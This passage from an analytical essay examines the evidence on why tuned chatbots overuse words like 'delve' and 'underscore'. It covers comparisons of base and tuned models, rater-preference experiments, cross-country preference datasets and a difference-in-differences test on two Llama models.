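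Vocabulary followed the same pattern. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as the human writers and "intricate" 119 times as often. The tuned Llama 3 models overused some of the same words, but less extremely. The larger one used "intricate" at 27 times the human rate. The base models had different oddities. The smaller one used "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because it repeated the name 308 times in one document. Reinhart and colleagues conclude that tuning introduced the bias in word choice. Their evidence is more convincing than a study of abstracts alone because it covers a range of genres. The tuned models also drifted into this dense style even when they had 500 words of somebody else's style to follow.

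*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) also found that base models wrote most like people. The base version of Llama 3.1 did best overall, and davinci-002, an old OpenAI base model, did very well. But GPT-3.5, used in a mode that continues a text, did very well with one setting for randomness and came second to last with another. A researcher who chose the wrong setting could mistake its effect for an effect of training.

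Base models also write differently from people. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) cites research by Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues in which untuned models wrote news with less grammatical variety than journalists did. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) checked 24 features of style and found that OLMo-1B, a small open model, departed from human text by more than 10 per cent on 18 of them before tuning and on 22 afterwards. The size of the departures increased far more than their number. On average, the base version used the features at about 8 times the human rate and the tuned version at about 105 times, though a few extreme cases, especially headings, dominate those averages. The tuned version used "in conclusion" about 250 times as often as people do.

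Tuning can also remove a habit. *The Last Fingerprint* compared essays by the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found four em dashes in about 8,200 words from the base version and none in about 9,200 words from the tuned one. Four dashes are very little evidence, but heavy use of em dashes, which is notorious in some chatbots, evidently doesn't follow automatically from training on human feedback and depends on what a particular developer rewarded.

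### Separating demonstrations from preference training

Meta publishes Llama before and after all of its tuning, so comparing the two versions can't separate the effects of training on demonstrations from those of training on preferences. A few developers also publish the version in between. For OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Tülu 3, which builds on Llama 3.1, researchers can compare the base model, the model after training on demonstrations, and the model after preference training with DPO.

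*Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) uses them to trace a Mandarin pattern that Chinese readers complain chatbots overuse, *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"), the counterpart of the English "it's not X, it's Y". The researchers put 1,061 Chinese prompts to 12 versions of five open models. The table shows how much each training stage increased the pattern's frequency, in occurrences per 10,000 characters.

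| Model | Added after demonstrations | Added after preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 0.019 | 0.154 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.077 | 0.124 |
| InternLM2 | 0.165 | not tested |
| MiMo | 0.131 | not tested |
| DeepSeekMath | 0.015 | not tested |

Every step raised the frequency, and in the two models with both stages, preference training added more. This is roughly what we would expect if demonstrations introduced the habit and choices amplified it. The numbers are fragile, though. When Peng and colleagues left out answers that had been cut off, OLMo 2's frequency fell after demonstrations instead of rising. Much of MiMo's rise came from a few answers that repeated the pattern many times.

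Peng and colleagues could also inspect the preference data, which is impossible with ChatGPT. The pattern appeared in 86 preferred answers and 75 rejected ones among about 272,000 pairs for Tülu 3, and in 253 preferred and 200 rejected among about 377,000 pairs for OLMo 2. After adjusting for the length of the answers and the proportion of Chinese text, they found no clear preference for the pattern in either set. The pattern may therefore have spread because it tends to occur in answers that are better or longer for other reasons. Shapira and colleagues raised this possibility for any trait of an answer.

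These open models also did not overuse the pattern. Ten of the 12 versions used it less than 0.5 times per 10,000 Chinese characters, compared with 0.94 in the human comparison texts. Five commercial models from 2026 used it between 2.4 and 8.7 times. Whatever causes the commercial models to use it so often is either missing from the open models or much weaker in them.

How much each stage matters also depends on the data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed two versions of OLMo 3, called Think and Instruct, through the same sequence of training stages with different data. They drew 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Think lost 62 per cent of the base model's variety when it trained on demonstrations, and preference training removed only another 4 points. Instruct lost 38 per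 cent at the first stage and 23 points at the second. The data were not the only difference, because Instruct started from a copy of Think that had already trained on demonstrations. The answers also lost variety only in meaning, while their vocabulary stayed as varied as before or became more so. But if the same stages can have such different effects on two versions of one model, a result for Llama can't be assumed to hold for ChatGPT.

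Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report something similar for style in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. In the two training sequences they examined, a model's own conventions appeared when it trained on demonstrations, and preference training then strengthened some differences between models and weakened others. It is therefore risky to attribute every difference between Llama Instruct and Llama Base to the raters' choices.

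Demonstrations may also matter more in recent models because they can come from other models, as many did for OLMo 3. Think learned from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and the sources for Instruct included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Copying people's prose could not produce a large excess of words such as "underscore". But if the demonstrations already use the word as often as chatbots do, imitating them is enough to reproduce the overuse, even if no rater prefers it.

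### Overused words from one version to the next

A chatbot's favourite words can change considerably from one model to the next. In the abstracts that Juzek and Ward had OpenAI's models write, "delves" was about eight times rarer with GPT-4o-mini than with GPT-3.5, and "underscore" was 75 times more common. Counting "underscores" and "underscoring" as well, the verb went from 89 to 2,728 uses per million words, or about one in every two 200-word abstracts. "Garnered" rose from 21 to 173 per million, while "boasts" almost disappeared. If these words came from the raters' variety of English, one might expect them to stay fairly stable, since a country's English changes slowly.

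Use of "delves" fell, but the plain form "delve" hardly changed, at 19 per million in the older model and 18 in the newer one, GPT-4o-mini. The fall may be mostly a decline in the stock opening "This study delves into" rather than in the verb generally.

Juzek and Ward offer several possible reasons for these changes. OpenAI may have intervened, raters may have grown tired of "delve", or the prompt may be partly responsible, since they told GPT-4o-mini to act as a world-leading scientist. They noticed no difference when they tried a plainer prompt on GPT-4o with 500 abstracts, so the prompt probably isn't the main reason.

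The turnover doesn't refute the rater-imprint explanation, because training can magnify a very small change in taste. With a drift penalty of 0.02, the formula given earlier turns a preference of about 52 per cent into a 75-fold increase, which is the size of the jump in "underscore". A change in taste that small could come from new raters in the same country, new instructions for the same raters, or a new mix of prompts. If changes this small can decide which word a chatbot overuses, the word is poor evidence of where the raters learned English.

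Later models still overuse "underscore", or at least words with its meaning. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) describes a study by Juzek in which GPT-4.1 overused a verb meaning "emphasize" in 24 of 34 languages. The habit could have carried over from English, since most tuning data is probably in English. It could equally be a general tendency to tell readers what matters, which no single variety of English would explain.

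The words that the most models overuse depend heavily on what the models are writing. According to *Antislop* (2025), "flickered" is among the 120 most overused words of 66 out of 67 models, and "gaze" is on the list for 54. "Delve" is not among the 20 most widely shared words. Most of those 20, such as "muttered" and "whispered", are typical of novels, so the models were presumably writing fiction, and the ranking can't show whether they still overuse "delve" in abstracts. But many models can overuse the same words even when those words have no obvious link to business English in Lagos.

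Chatbots' grammar has changed less than their vocabulary. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families still overuse participle clauses and nominalizations in almost every kind of writing, as Reinhart and colleagues had found earlier. Researchers looking for the raters' influence might learn more from these constructions than from single words, because the constructions have persisted through several changes of model.

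Models from different companies are growing less alike on most measures of style. Qiu and colleagues compared releases from five model families between 2024 and 2026, using 25 measures that ranged from vocabulary to the way an answer opens. Answers from the same model grew more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models grew further apart on 14 of 21. If one shared workforce were the main influence on how chatbots write, their styles should converge. The growing differences suggest that each company's own data and rules matter a good deal, at least for the broad features the study measured.

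### From the stage to the people

Even if preference training caused all of the increase in Llama 3.2's use of "underscore", the comparison would not show whether the cause was the raters' English, their haste or age, a company guideline or a faulty reward model. Reinhart and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o and tuned Llama differ because people rated them differently or because the companies tuned them on different tasks, but say they can't be more precise because the companies don't document the process.

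Some of the differences probably have little to do with anyone's variety of English. Reinhart and colleagues found that tuned models used certain obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people do. Company rules are a more likely explanation for this than raters' taste.

Open models don't solve the problem, even though researchers can read their training data. A GPT model judged some of the preference pairs used to train OLMo 3 Instruct, and GPT models wrote many of its demonstrations. Tracing OLMo's style to its source therefore leads to OpenAI's chatbots, whose raters OpenAI has not identified. Comparing a model before and after tuning can show at which stage a habit appears, but not which people it came from, or whether it came from people at all.

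Peng and colleagues propose an experiment that could go further. A developer would start from one model, keep the prompts and the amount of training fixed, change only the preference pairs that contain the habit, and repeat the training several times. The same design would test the rater-imprint explanation if the pairs stayed the same and raters from different countries chose between the responses.

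## Experiments on which wording raters prefer

Juzek and Ward have tested twice whether people prefer texts with the words that chatbots overuse, first with people in India and then with people mostly in Africa. Both times they recruited through Prolific, a website for survey participants, and paid about $15 an hour. Participants saw two abstracts of the same research side by side, one with the overused words and one without, and chose the one they preferred. In the first experiment, participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the overused words, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the second, they slightly preferred the abstracts with them.

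### The first experiment

ChatGPT-3.5 produced the first pairs by rewriting short PubMed abstracts from 2020 in two ways. For one version, the prompt suggested four of the 21 overused words from Juzek and Ward's study of abstracts, and a script made ChatGPT revise until at least three of the 21 appeared. For the other, the script rejected any text containing one of the 21 words or one of 21 similar words.

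In well over half of the 200 pairs, ChatGPT put "delve" in the first sentence, as in "This study delves into". Juzek and Ward used 15 of these pairs and 15 others, so that participants would be less likely to guess the experiment's purpose. They also made 30 comparison pairs in which neither abstract had the overused words.

Each of the 201 participants in India judged 20 pairs, only five of which tested the words. Juzek and Ward discarded all data from participants who failed an attention check or finished fewer than ten pairs. They also discarded individual ratings made implausibly fast. That left 607 ratings of the test pairs, about 60 per cent of those possible. The table gives the results, with shares calculated from the paper's coefficients. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large between the test pairs and the comparison pairs if the words had no effect.

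| Pairs | Chose the version with overused words | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| "Delve" in the first sentence | 42% | 0.023 |
| Other pairs | 52% | 0.651 |
| All test pairs | about 47% | 0.174 |

Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants had become wary of "delve". People who take online surveys tend to be young and interested in technology, so they may well have read that the word is a sign of ChatGPT. If so, the result reflects the word's notoriety. The people who rated OpenAI's models in 2022 could not have reacted the same way, because the word was not yet notorious.

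The experiment also can't separate the effect of a word from the effect of its position. In one published example from the "other" group, the abstract with overused words ends by "delving into the intricate mechanisms" of a bacterial signal. Participants may have objected to "delve" only where it was most conspicuous, or they may have objected to a stock opening.

Juzek and Ward criticise their own materials. Requiring an abstract to include "surpasses" was bound to make it worse if the study had nothing to do with exceeding or outperforming. In their example about spinal injuries, the findings awkwardly "surpass previous knowledge". Such forced wording would hide any preference people have for the words.

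Participants chose between two abstracts written by ChatGPT, one somewhat more typical of its prose than the other. Even the abstracts without overused words were not plain. The script blocked only exact forms, so it rejected "emphasizing" but allowed "emphasize", and both published examples contain "crucial", another word that researchers associate with chatbots.

The sample was also too small to detect a slight preference reliably. With about 300 ratings in each half of the test, the margin of error is nearly 6 percentage points either way, so the 52 per cent for the other pairs is compatible with anything from 46 to 57 per cent. An experiment would need about 3,400 independent ratings to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a preference of 52.4 per cent, which the second experiment found. Juzek and Ward acknowledge that they fell well short of their planned sample and call for a follow-up.

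### The second experiment

In their second experiment, Juzek and Ward stopped telling the model which words to use. GPT-4o reduced each of 50 abstracts to a list of keywords, and Llama 3.2 Instruct wrote 500 new abstracts from each list. The researchers kept only versions of 90 to 110 words. Because of the backlash against "delve", they also removed every version that contained any of the original 21 words. This left 8,710 of the 25,000 versions after both steps. The experiment therefore can't show whether raters like "delve", "intricate" or "underscore".

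To choose which versions to compare, they gave each word a score based on how much more often Llama Instruct used it than Llama Base did, as measured in their comparison of the two models. If $f_B$ and $f_I$ are the word's occurrences per million in Base and Instruct, the score is the percentage increase divided by 1,000:

$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{1}{1000}\times\frac{f_I - f_B}{f_B}\times 100$$

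An abstract's score is the sum of the scores of its words. The table gives a few examples.

| Word | Increase from Base to Instruct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 8,343% | 8.3 |
| firstly | 4,794% | 4.8 |
| generalizability | 3,124% | 3.1 |
| radar | 2,591% | 2.6 |
| secondly | 1,598% | 1.6 |
| revolutionize | 1,160% | 1.2 |
| of | 2% | 0.002 |

For each of the 50 subjects, Juzek and Ward paired the highest- and lowest-scoring versions of the abstract. They matched the two abstracts in each pair for length, then kept the 30 pairs with the largest score gaps. The high-scoring abstracts averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7.

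Adding up percentages gives a few words a large influence on an abstract's score. A single "nuanced" adds more than the average high-scoring abstract's total, although Base used the word too rarely for its score to be reliable. An abstract that began its points with "firstly" and "secondly" would get 6.4 for those two words, and readers might prefer it because it was easier to follow. Juzek and Ward looked through the pairs and saw no clear pattern of this kind, but they can't rule out that high-scoring abstracts also differ in sentence structure or style. They acknowledge that topic words such as "radar" add noise, which would make a real preference harder to detect.

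Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is official or widely used. The participants' average age was 30, and 90 per cent were in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia. Each judged 20 of the test pairs, along with five pairs that checked attention and language skills. Juzek and Ward excluded 46.8 per cent of the participants, most of them for failing to follow an instruction hidden in the text. The remaining 213 people supplied 4,039 ratings, about 135 for each pair.

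Participants chose the high-scoring abstract 52.4 per cent of the time. Juzek and Ward found that this differed significantly from an even split (chi-square = 9.4, p < 0.01) and concluded that participants systematically prefer texts with more of these words.

### Testing the 52.4 per cent

The chi-square test treats the 4,039 ratings as if each came from a different person judging a different pair. Under that assumption, random choices would produce a result this uneven only about twice in a thousand experiments. But the ratings came from 213 people judging 30 pairs. If the high-scoring abstract in one pair happened to be better, about 135 people could have preferred it for a reason unrelated to vocabulary.

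Juzek and Ward therefore also fitted a mixed model, which allows for differences between pairs and between people. It estimated the share of high-scoring choices at 0.524, with $z = 33.20$, which they describe as highly significant. But the $z$ value compares the share with zero rather than with one half, the share expected if the words made no difference, so it shows only that participants sometimes chose the high-scoring abstract.

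Juzek and Ward do not report the comparison with one half, but it follows from their figures. The standard error, a measure of how far the estimate is likely to be off, is the estimate divided by $z$:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{0.524}{33.20} \approx 0.0158, \qquad z_{\text{against chance}} = \frac{0.524 - 0.5}{0.0158} \approx 1.5$$

A $z$ of 1.5 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.13, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 49.3 to 55.5 per cent, which includes the 50 per cent expected if raters had no preference.

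The two tests give different results because they test different claims. The chi-square result is good evidence that people chose the high-scoring abstract more than half the time across these particular 30 pairs. The mixed model tests whether they would do so with other abstracts of the same kind, as they would have to if raters' taste explains how chatbots write. The experiment suggests they would, since its best estimate is a slight preference for the words, but the evidence is inconclusive.

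A more precise estimate would have required more pairs, because adding raters would not have helped much. Juzek and Ward call the variance between pairs low, at 0.006, but its square root is nearly 0.08, so pairs typically differed from the average by about 8 percentage points, more than three times the overall preference. With that much variation and only 30 pairs, the standard error would be about 0.014 even with an unlimited number of raters.

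The reported variance between participants, 0.104, is harder to interpret. If it describes differences between 213 people, the standard error should be about 0.027 and the $z$ against chance about 0.9. It would also mean that some people nearly always chose the high-scoring abstract and others hardly ever did, which is hard to believe when the abstracts differed so subtly. The software may have counted ordinary noise as differences between people. The preference is not significant under either interpretation.

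The uncertainty matters more here than in most surveys, because preference training can turn a slight preference into a large change in word frequency. If the true figure were 49.3 per cent, training would make the words rarer, while at 55.5 per cent it would make them far more common.

### Why "nuanced" went the other way

After seeing the results, Juzek and Ward noticed that pairs in which the high-scoring abstract contained "nuanced" had unusually large gaps in score. Participants chose the high-scoring abstract 46.6 per cent of the time in those pairs, compared with 54.5 per cent in the others. Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" stood out and put readers off, as "delve" may have done in India, but say they need more data to confirm this.

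The gaps are large because a single "nuanced" adds 8.3 to the score. The dislike is less certain than it looks. For the two percentages to average 52.4, about eight of the 30 pairs must have contained the word, and pairs vary so much that eight could easily share some other weakness. The 54.5 per cent for the remaining pairs is stronger evidence of a preference than the overall figure, but dropping the least favourable pairs after seeing the results will raise any average.

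If the dislike is real, it complicates the argument that raters' taste explains Llama's vocabulary. If Meta's raters had felt as these participants did, preference training should have made "nuanced" rarer, but the word became far more common. Perhaps Meta's raters liked the word because nobody had yet told them it was a sign of AI. Or perhaps they were indifferent to it, and it spread through demonstrations or through answers they liked for other reasons.

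In both experiments, the most conspicuous words did worst. Raters may be more likely to reward words they don't notice, which could explain the less famous words on the list, but there is still no experimental evidence that they prefer "delve", the word that started the argument.

### Who took part

Neither experiment had a comparison group in the United States or Britain, so a preference among African or Indian participants for the overused words can't be attributed to their variety of English. Americans might have chosen the same abstracts just as often. Juzek and Ward acknowledge this and leave open whether age, location, dialect or the rating task explains the preference. Comparing the two experiments doesn't settle the question either, because they used different models, words and ways of producing the abstracts, and the result from India is too imprecise to contradict the one from Africa.

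The second experiment may also have included few people who write the English that the theory is about. Juzek and Ward list 29 permitted countries, including Nigeria, Kenya and the Philippines, but do not say how many participants came from each. In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024) counted the Prolific members who spoke fluent English and lived in the country where they were born. All 6,584 of those in Africa were in South Africa. Fleisig and colleagues had also found that Prolific did not operate in Nigeria or Kenya. The site may have expanded by the time of the second experiment, but gaps remained even later. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) had to drop Zimbabwe and Malaysia from the human evaluation in *PLURAL*, a project on national values, because Prolific had too few participants there. A sample that was 90 per cent African could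 therefore have been mostly South African, in which case it would be weak evidence about business English in Lagos.

The participants could judge little except the writing. Most people know nothing about blood pressure targets after a spinal injury or peptides that block a bacterial messenger. Someone who can't tell which abstract is more accurate has to go by how it sounds, whatever country they come from. A rater comparing two emails to a landlord can also judge the content, and may care less about the vocabulary.

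Both experiments excluded the people who most resembled hurried raters. In the second, Juzek and Ward dropped ratings that took less than 40 per cent of the minimum time needed to read the text, along with all ratings from anyone who did this five or more times. This is sensible in a study of taste, but if haste makes raters go by impressive words, the exclusions would have weakened the effect. So would the pay, as Juzek and Ward recognise when they say that nobody can ethically recreate the conditions some raters work under. Comparing the faster and slower ratings that they kept would be a simple first test of whether haste matters.

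### Existing comparisons across countries

Two large public collections record which answers people in different countries preferred. For one of them, Kirk and colleagues had 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, talk to 21 language models and rate the answers on a sliding scale. The models' rankings varied with where the participants came from. Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among people from Africa than it did overall, and Llama-7b ranked seven places lower among people from Asia.

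Regional tastes may explain the differences in ranking, but the groups were small. The African group had 118 people and the Asian group 60, and Kirk and colleagues found that even rankings from random samples of 100 people vary a great deal. Participants also chose their own topics, so a model could rank higher in one region because people there asked questions it answered well.

The rankings provide little evidence about wording. Kirk and colleagues found that longer answers, numbered lists and closing questions raised scores, while line breaks and refusals lowered them. Together, the visible features they checked explained only 6 per cent of the variation in scores. They did not test vocabulary, but they published the answers and ratings, so someone else could check whether answers with more overused words received higher scores.

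Such a check could compare Americans and Britons, who make up 42 per cent of the participants by birth, with 91 South Africans. It could show little about the countries in the dispute, because only nineteen participants were born in Nigeria, seven in the Philippines and one in Kenya, and none of them still lived in their country of birth. The data also don't include which variety of English each person uses.

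The other collection, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), is much larger, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of answers, so differences between their choices don't come from asking different questions. In 44 per cent of the comparisons, people explained their choice in their own words. A researcher could search these explanations for remarks about vocabulary or tone and see whether Indians and Americans mention the same things.

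However, Zhang and colleagues designed the answers to differ in values. They asked a model to write several responses with diverse outlooks, such as a religious and a secular reply to someone grieving. An Indian rater who picks the religious reply may be choosing it for its message rather than its wording. About two thirds of the comparisons are not in English, and the study includes neither the Philippines nor any African country.

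Their reason for designing the answers this way also applies to wording. When models answered everyday questions in the usual way, a set of four answers typically contained no example of certain common values, so raters who held those values could not choose an answer that reflected them. An experiment on vocabulary likewise has to make sure that each pair offers a real choice of words. Juzek and Ward did this by taking the extremes from hundreds of versions.

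Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Preferences varied widely within every country, so nationality may be a poor guide to what a particular group of raters will like, especially if a company selected them for agreeing with its own staff.

Artificial data can't show which wording raters prefer. Agarwal and colleagues turned survey answers from 20 countries into about 500,000 preference examples, but they had language models write all of them in English, so that they could study values without differences in language. The answers that a "Nigerian" prefers would therefore use the vocabulary of GPT-5 Mini or DeepSeek.

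### American raters and polished mistakes

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) offers better evidence that raters in a rich country also judge by surface features. Wu and Aji recruited 377 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, all with excellent records on the site. GPT-4 answered 40 general questions in 12 ways, and the researchers edited the answers where necessary. Some answers were correct, and others contained invented facts, spelling mistakes or bad grammar. Each type had a version of about 100 words and one of about 50. Raters saw two answers at a time and had to wait 20 seconds before choosing. Twenty people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries judged a sample of 200 comparisons.

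Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Everyone starts at 1,000, and a higher number means more wins.

| Type of answer | American crowd raters | Experts | GPT-4 as rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
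| Grammatical mistakes, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |

The crowd raters ranked long answers with major errors above short correct ones. The errors were obvious. One answer about stress, for example, recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. The 55-point gap in Elo ratings means that crowd raters would prefer the long, wrong answer to the short, correct one about 58 per cent of the time, and experts would prefer it about 31 per cent of the time. The expert figures are rough, because each type of answer appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons.

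The crowd raters must have been responding to something in the answers, and length is the obvious candidate. Carelessness alone doesn't explain their ranking, because random choices would push all the ratings towards 1,000 without putting the wrong answer ahead of the right one. The crowd also treated bad grammar about as harshly as false information, while the experts were much more forgiving of bad grammar.

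Wu and Aji's study supports a large part of the rating-task explanation. Americans doing small paid tasks rewarded answers that looked thorough and correct, even when the content was absurd. Juzek and Ward cite this finding as a possible explanation of their own result. The study doesn't show that Americans favour "delve" or "nuanced", because every answer came from GPT-4, and Wu and Aji varied length and errors but not how elevated the vocabulary was. They also note that the rating criteria included level of detail, so raters who preferred longer answers were partly following instructions.

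GPT-4's choices are relevant because developers now often use chatbots as raters. It was much better than the crowd at recognising false answers, but it ranked answers with grammatical mistakes lowest of the four types in the table. An automated rater with these preferences would push a model strongly towards polished English, even without human raters.

### An experiment that could decide

The missing experiment would show the same pairs to people from several countries and vary working conditions independently of country. It could recruit people who went to school in Nigeria, Kenya, the Philippines, the United States and Britain, with similar numbers of younger and older adults in each group. A randomly chosen half of each group would work to a tight deadline, and the rest could take as long as they liked. Everyone would get the same guaranteed pay, which would avoid the worst of the ethical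 problem.

The texts should be things people ask chatbots for, such as emails and explanations. An editor would make two versions of each, identical except for one choice of wording, such as "delve into" or "look into", "underscores" or "shows", or "it is" or "it's". Changing one expression at a time would show which words people respond to, which neither existing experiment can do. There should be several hundred texts, because 30 proved too few.

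Participants would also write a few answers of their own before seeing any pairs. If raters pass their own habits on to chatbots, as the rater-imprint explanation holds, participants who write "delve" or avoid contractions should be more likely to prefer answers that do the same. If Nigerians used "delve" more than Americans but chose answers containing it no more often, the explanation would fail for preference training, though it could still hold for demonstrations.

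If the explanation is correct, Nigerians should favour "delve into" more than Americans of the same age do, with or without a deadline. If haste is responsible, the deadline should increase the preference by a similar amount in every country. A preference found only among younger people, in every country, would suggest a generational change. These effects could occur together, and the design would give an estimate of each.

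An experiment comparing raters in Lagos and Nairobi with another group would have to be large. Distinguishing a group that chooses a word 52.4 per cent of the time from one with no preference takes about 6,800 ratings from each group, even if every rating is independent. At 20 ratings per person, each group needs 340 people, or about 640 recruits if the researchers lose as many as Juzek and Ward did. They would probably have to recruit in Lagos and Nairobi through local universities or the companies that employ raters, because Prolific has had so few members there. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, hired through a data-labelling platform.

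Publicity about AI vocabulary is a harder problem. Anyone recruited today may have heard that "delve" is a sign of a chatbot, and their reaction won't show what a rater would have thought in 2022. Researchers could partly avoid this by testing words that the newest models overuse but nobody has written about yet, and by asking participants at the end which words they associate with AI. They could then train separate copies of one model on each group's choices, as in Peng and colleagues' proposed design, to see whether any difference in taste remains after training.

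OpenAI could answer much of the question without recruiting new raters, because its raters ranked answers for InstructGPT before the public had any opinion about "delve". If the company still has those rankings and knows where each rater lived, it could count how often raters in the Philippines, Bangladesh and the United States preferred the answer that contained the word.

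## A natural experiment with two Llama models

Nobody has yet trained copies of one model on the choices of raters from different countries, but a rough substitute became possible when Remotasks left Nigeria in March 2024. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3.1 in July 2024. If Nigerians on Remotasks helped tune Llama 2 but not Llama 3.1, only Llama 2 should show the influence of their English. Chooi tested this prediction in a paper for a workshop in Rabat in March 2026. It is probably the most direct published test of the rater-imprint explanation. The result agrees with the explanation, but the effect is very small and has several other possible causes.

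### The comparison

Chooi used four models: the base and chat versions of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, and the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. He left out Llama 3, which Meta released six weeks after the withdrawal, because Nigerians might still have rated it. Each model answered the prompts in AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, two standard sets of test questions for chatbots, using up to 512 tokens per answer. He then measured how much each model's writing differed from the written Nigerian collection and the American sample in which he had counted "delve".

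His reasoning follows a method called difference-in-differences. When one state raises its minimum wage and a neighboring state doesn't, for example, economists compare the change in employment in the two states, so anything that affects both equally cancels out. Here the comparison is between the changes from base model to tuned model, and the use of Nigerian raters takes the place of the higher wage. The method gives the right answer only if tuning would have shifted both models in the same way without the Nigerian raters.

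### Distances between sets of word pairs

For each body of text, Chooi calculated what share of all the pairs of neighbouring words each particular pair made up. He then compared two sets of shares using the Jensen-Shannon distance. If pair $i$ has the share $P_i$ in one text and $Q_i$ in the other, and $M_i$ is the average of the two, the distance is

$$D(P,Q)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}}$$

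The distance ranges from 0, for texts with identical shares, to 1, for texts with no pair in common. Suppose two writers used only the pairs "it is" and "it's a", one in the proportion 80 to 20 and the other 50 to 50. The averages are 65 and 35 per cent, and the distance is 0.27. Real texts contain many rare pairs, most of which appear in only one of the two texts, so distances are large even between similar texts. The distance between the Nigerian and American collections is 0.6617.

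The table gives the distances for the four models. The gap is the distance to American English minus the distance to Nigerian English, so a larger gap means a model's writing is relatively closer to the Nigerian texts.

| Model | Distance to American English | Distance to Nigerian English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 0.7062 | 0.6913 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2 chat | 0.7128 | 0.6946 | 0.0182 |
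| Llama 3.1 base | 0.7064 | 0.6915 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 0.7224 | 0.7091 | 0.0133 |

The two base models have the same gap. Tuning raised it by 0.0033 for Llama 2 and lowered it by 0.0016 for Llama 3.1. Chooi describes this as Llama 2 moving toward Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 moving away from it, and considers it plausible that Nigerian raters account for the difference.

Tuning moved both models further from both collections, so a model moved "toward" one collection only in the sense that it moved less far from it than from the other. Llama 2 ended up 0.0033 further from the Nigerian texts and 0.0066 further from the American ones. Llama 3.1 moved much more, by 0.0176 and 0.0160 respectively.

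Chooi also reports the distances between the models, which suggest that most of the changes from tuning were common to both. The two tuned models are 0.6011 apart, while Llama 2 chat is 0.6486 from its own base model and Llama 3.1 Instruct is 0.6691 from its own, so each tuned model writes more like the other than like the model it came from. This is partly because base models often fail to answer. When he asked for famous actors who had started on Broadway, a Llama 3 base model twice wrote the same paragraph about Broadway being a street in New York. Even so, if raters in different countries did make the two tuned models differ, their effect was weak compared with whatever made the models alike.

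### Whether the shifts are real

Chooi gives no confidence interval or significance test for the shifts, so it isn't clear that they exceed the variation between runs of the same model. He could estimate that variation by running each model several times, or by recalculating the distances with random subsets of the prompts. Without such a check, the prediction is fairly easy to satisfy, because any two tuned models will differ somewhat on this measure and chance alone would put Llama 2 on the Nigerian side half the time.

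Sample size may also have contributed. Smaller samples miss more of the rare pairs, which makes the measured distance larger on average. Llama 2 chat produced about 224,000 pairs and its base model about 257,000, so some of the chat model's movement away from both collections may come from its smaller sample. This should affect the two distances similarly but not necessarily equally, and even a slight difference could matter when the shift is 0.0033.

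The gap of 0.0149 in the base models is odd. Both models were already closer to the Nigerian collection than to the American one before any rater had compared answers, even though they had learned mainly from the internet, which Chooi describes as predominantly American English. Sample size can't explain this, because the Nigerian collection is much smaller and should seem further away. The difference in text type is the more likely reason, since the American sample seems to contain more casual writing and less explanatory prose.

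If so, the gap may measure how much a model writes like an essayist rather than how Nigerian its English is. Subtracting the base model's gap accounts for where the model started, but it doesn't change what the gap measures. Llama 2 could have moved "toward Nigerian English" by learning to explain things in complete, careful sentences. Chooi accepts that the kinds of text might explain more of his result than style does. A simple test would be to measure the distance to American academic writing alone. If tuning brought Llama 2 relatively closer to that as well, the result could be explained without Nigerian raters.

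### Contractions

To find the habits behind the shift, Chooi gave every word pair a score. If $r$ is the pair's share of a body of text, the score is

$$(r_{\text{Nigerian}}-r_{\text{American}})\times\big[(r_{\text{L2 chat}}-r_{\text{L2 base}})-(r_{\text{L3.1 Instruct}}-r_{\text{L3.1 base}})\big]$$

A pair scores highly if Nigerians use it more than Americans do and tuning favoured it more in Llama 2 than in Llama 3.1. It also scores highly if Americans use it more and tuning favoured it more in Llama 3.1. Chooi lists the top ten pairs of each kind. The Nigerian list includes "it is" and "is not", and the American list includes "it's a" and "it's not". He concludes that tuning led Llama 2 away from contractions and Llama 3.1 towards them, as one would expect if people schooled in formal English had rated only Llama 2.

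This is the most interesting finding in the study, because contractions are common enough to measure and have an independent link to Nigerian schooling. But the score can't show that tuning made Llama 2 use fewer of them. "It is" would get the same score whether tuning made Llama 2 use it 100 more times per million pairs and left Llama 3.1 unchanged, or left Llama 2 unchanged and made Llama 3.1 use it 100 fewer times. Chooi writes in his abstract that the tuned Llama 2 models used significantly fewer contractions, but he reports neither the number of contractions in each model's text nor a test of the difference. Llama 2 chat still used some, since a travel blog post he prints as a sample of its writing includes "I'll".

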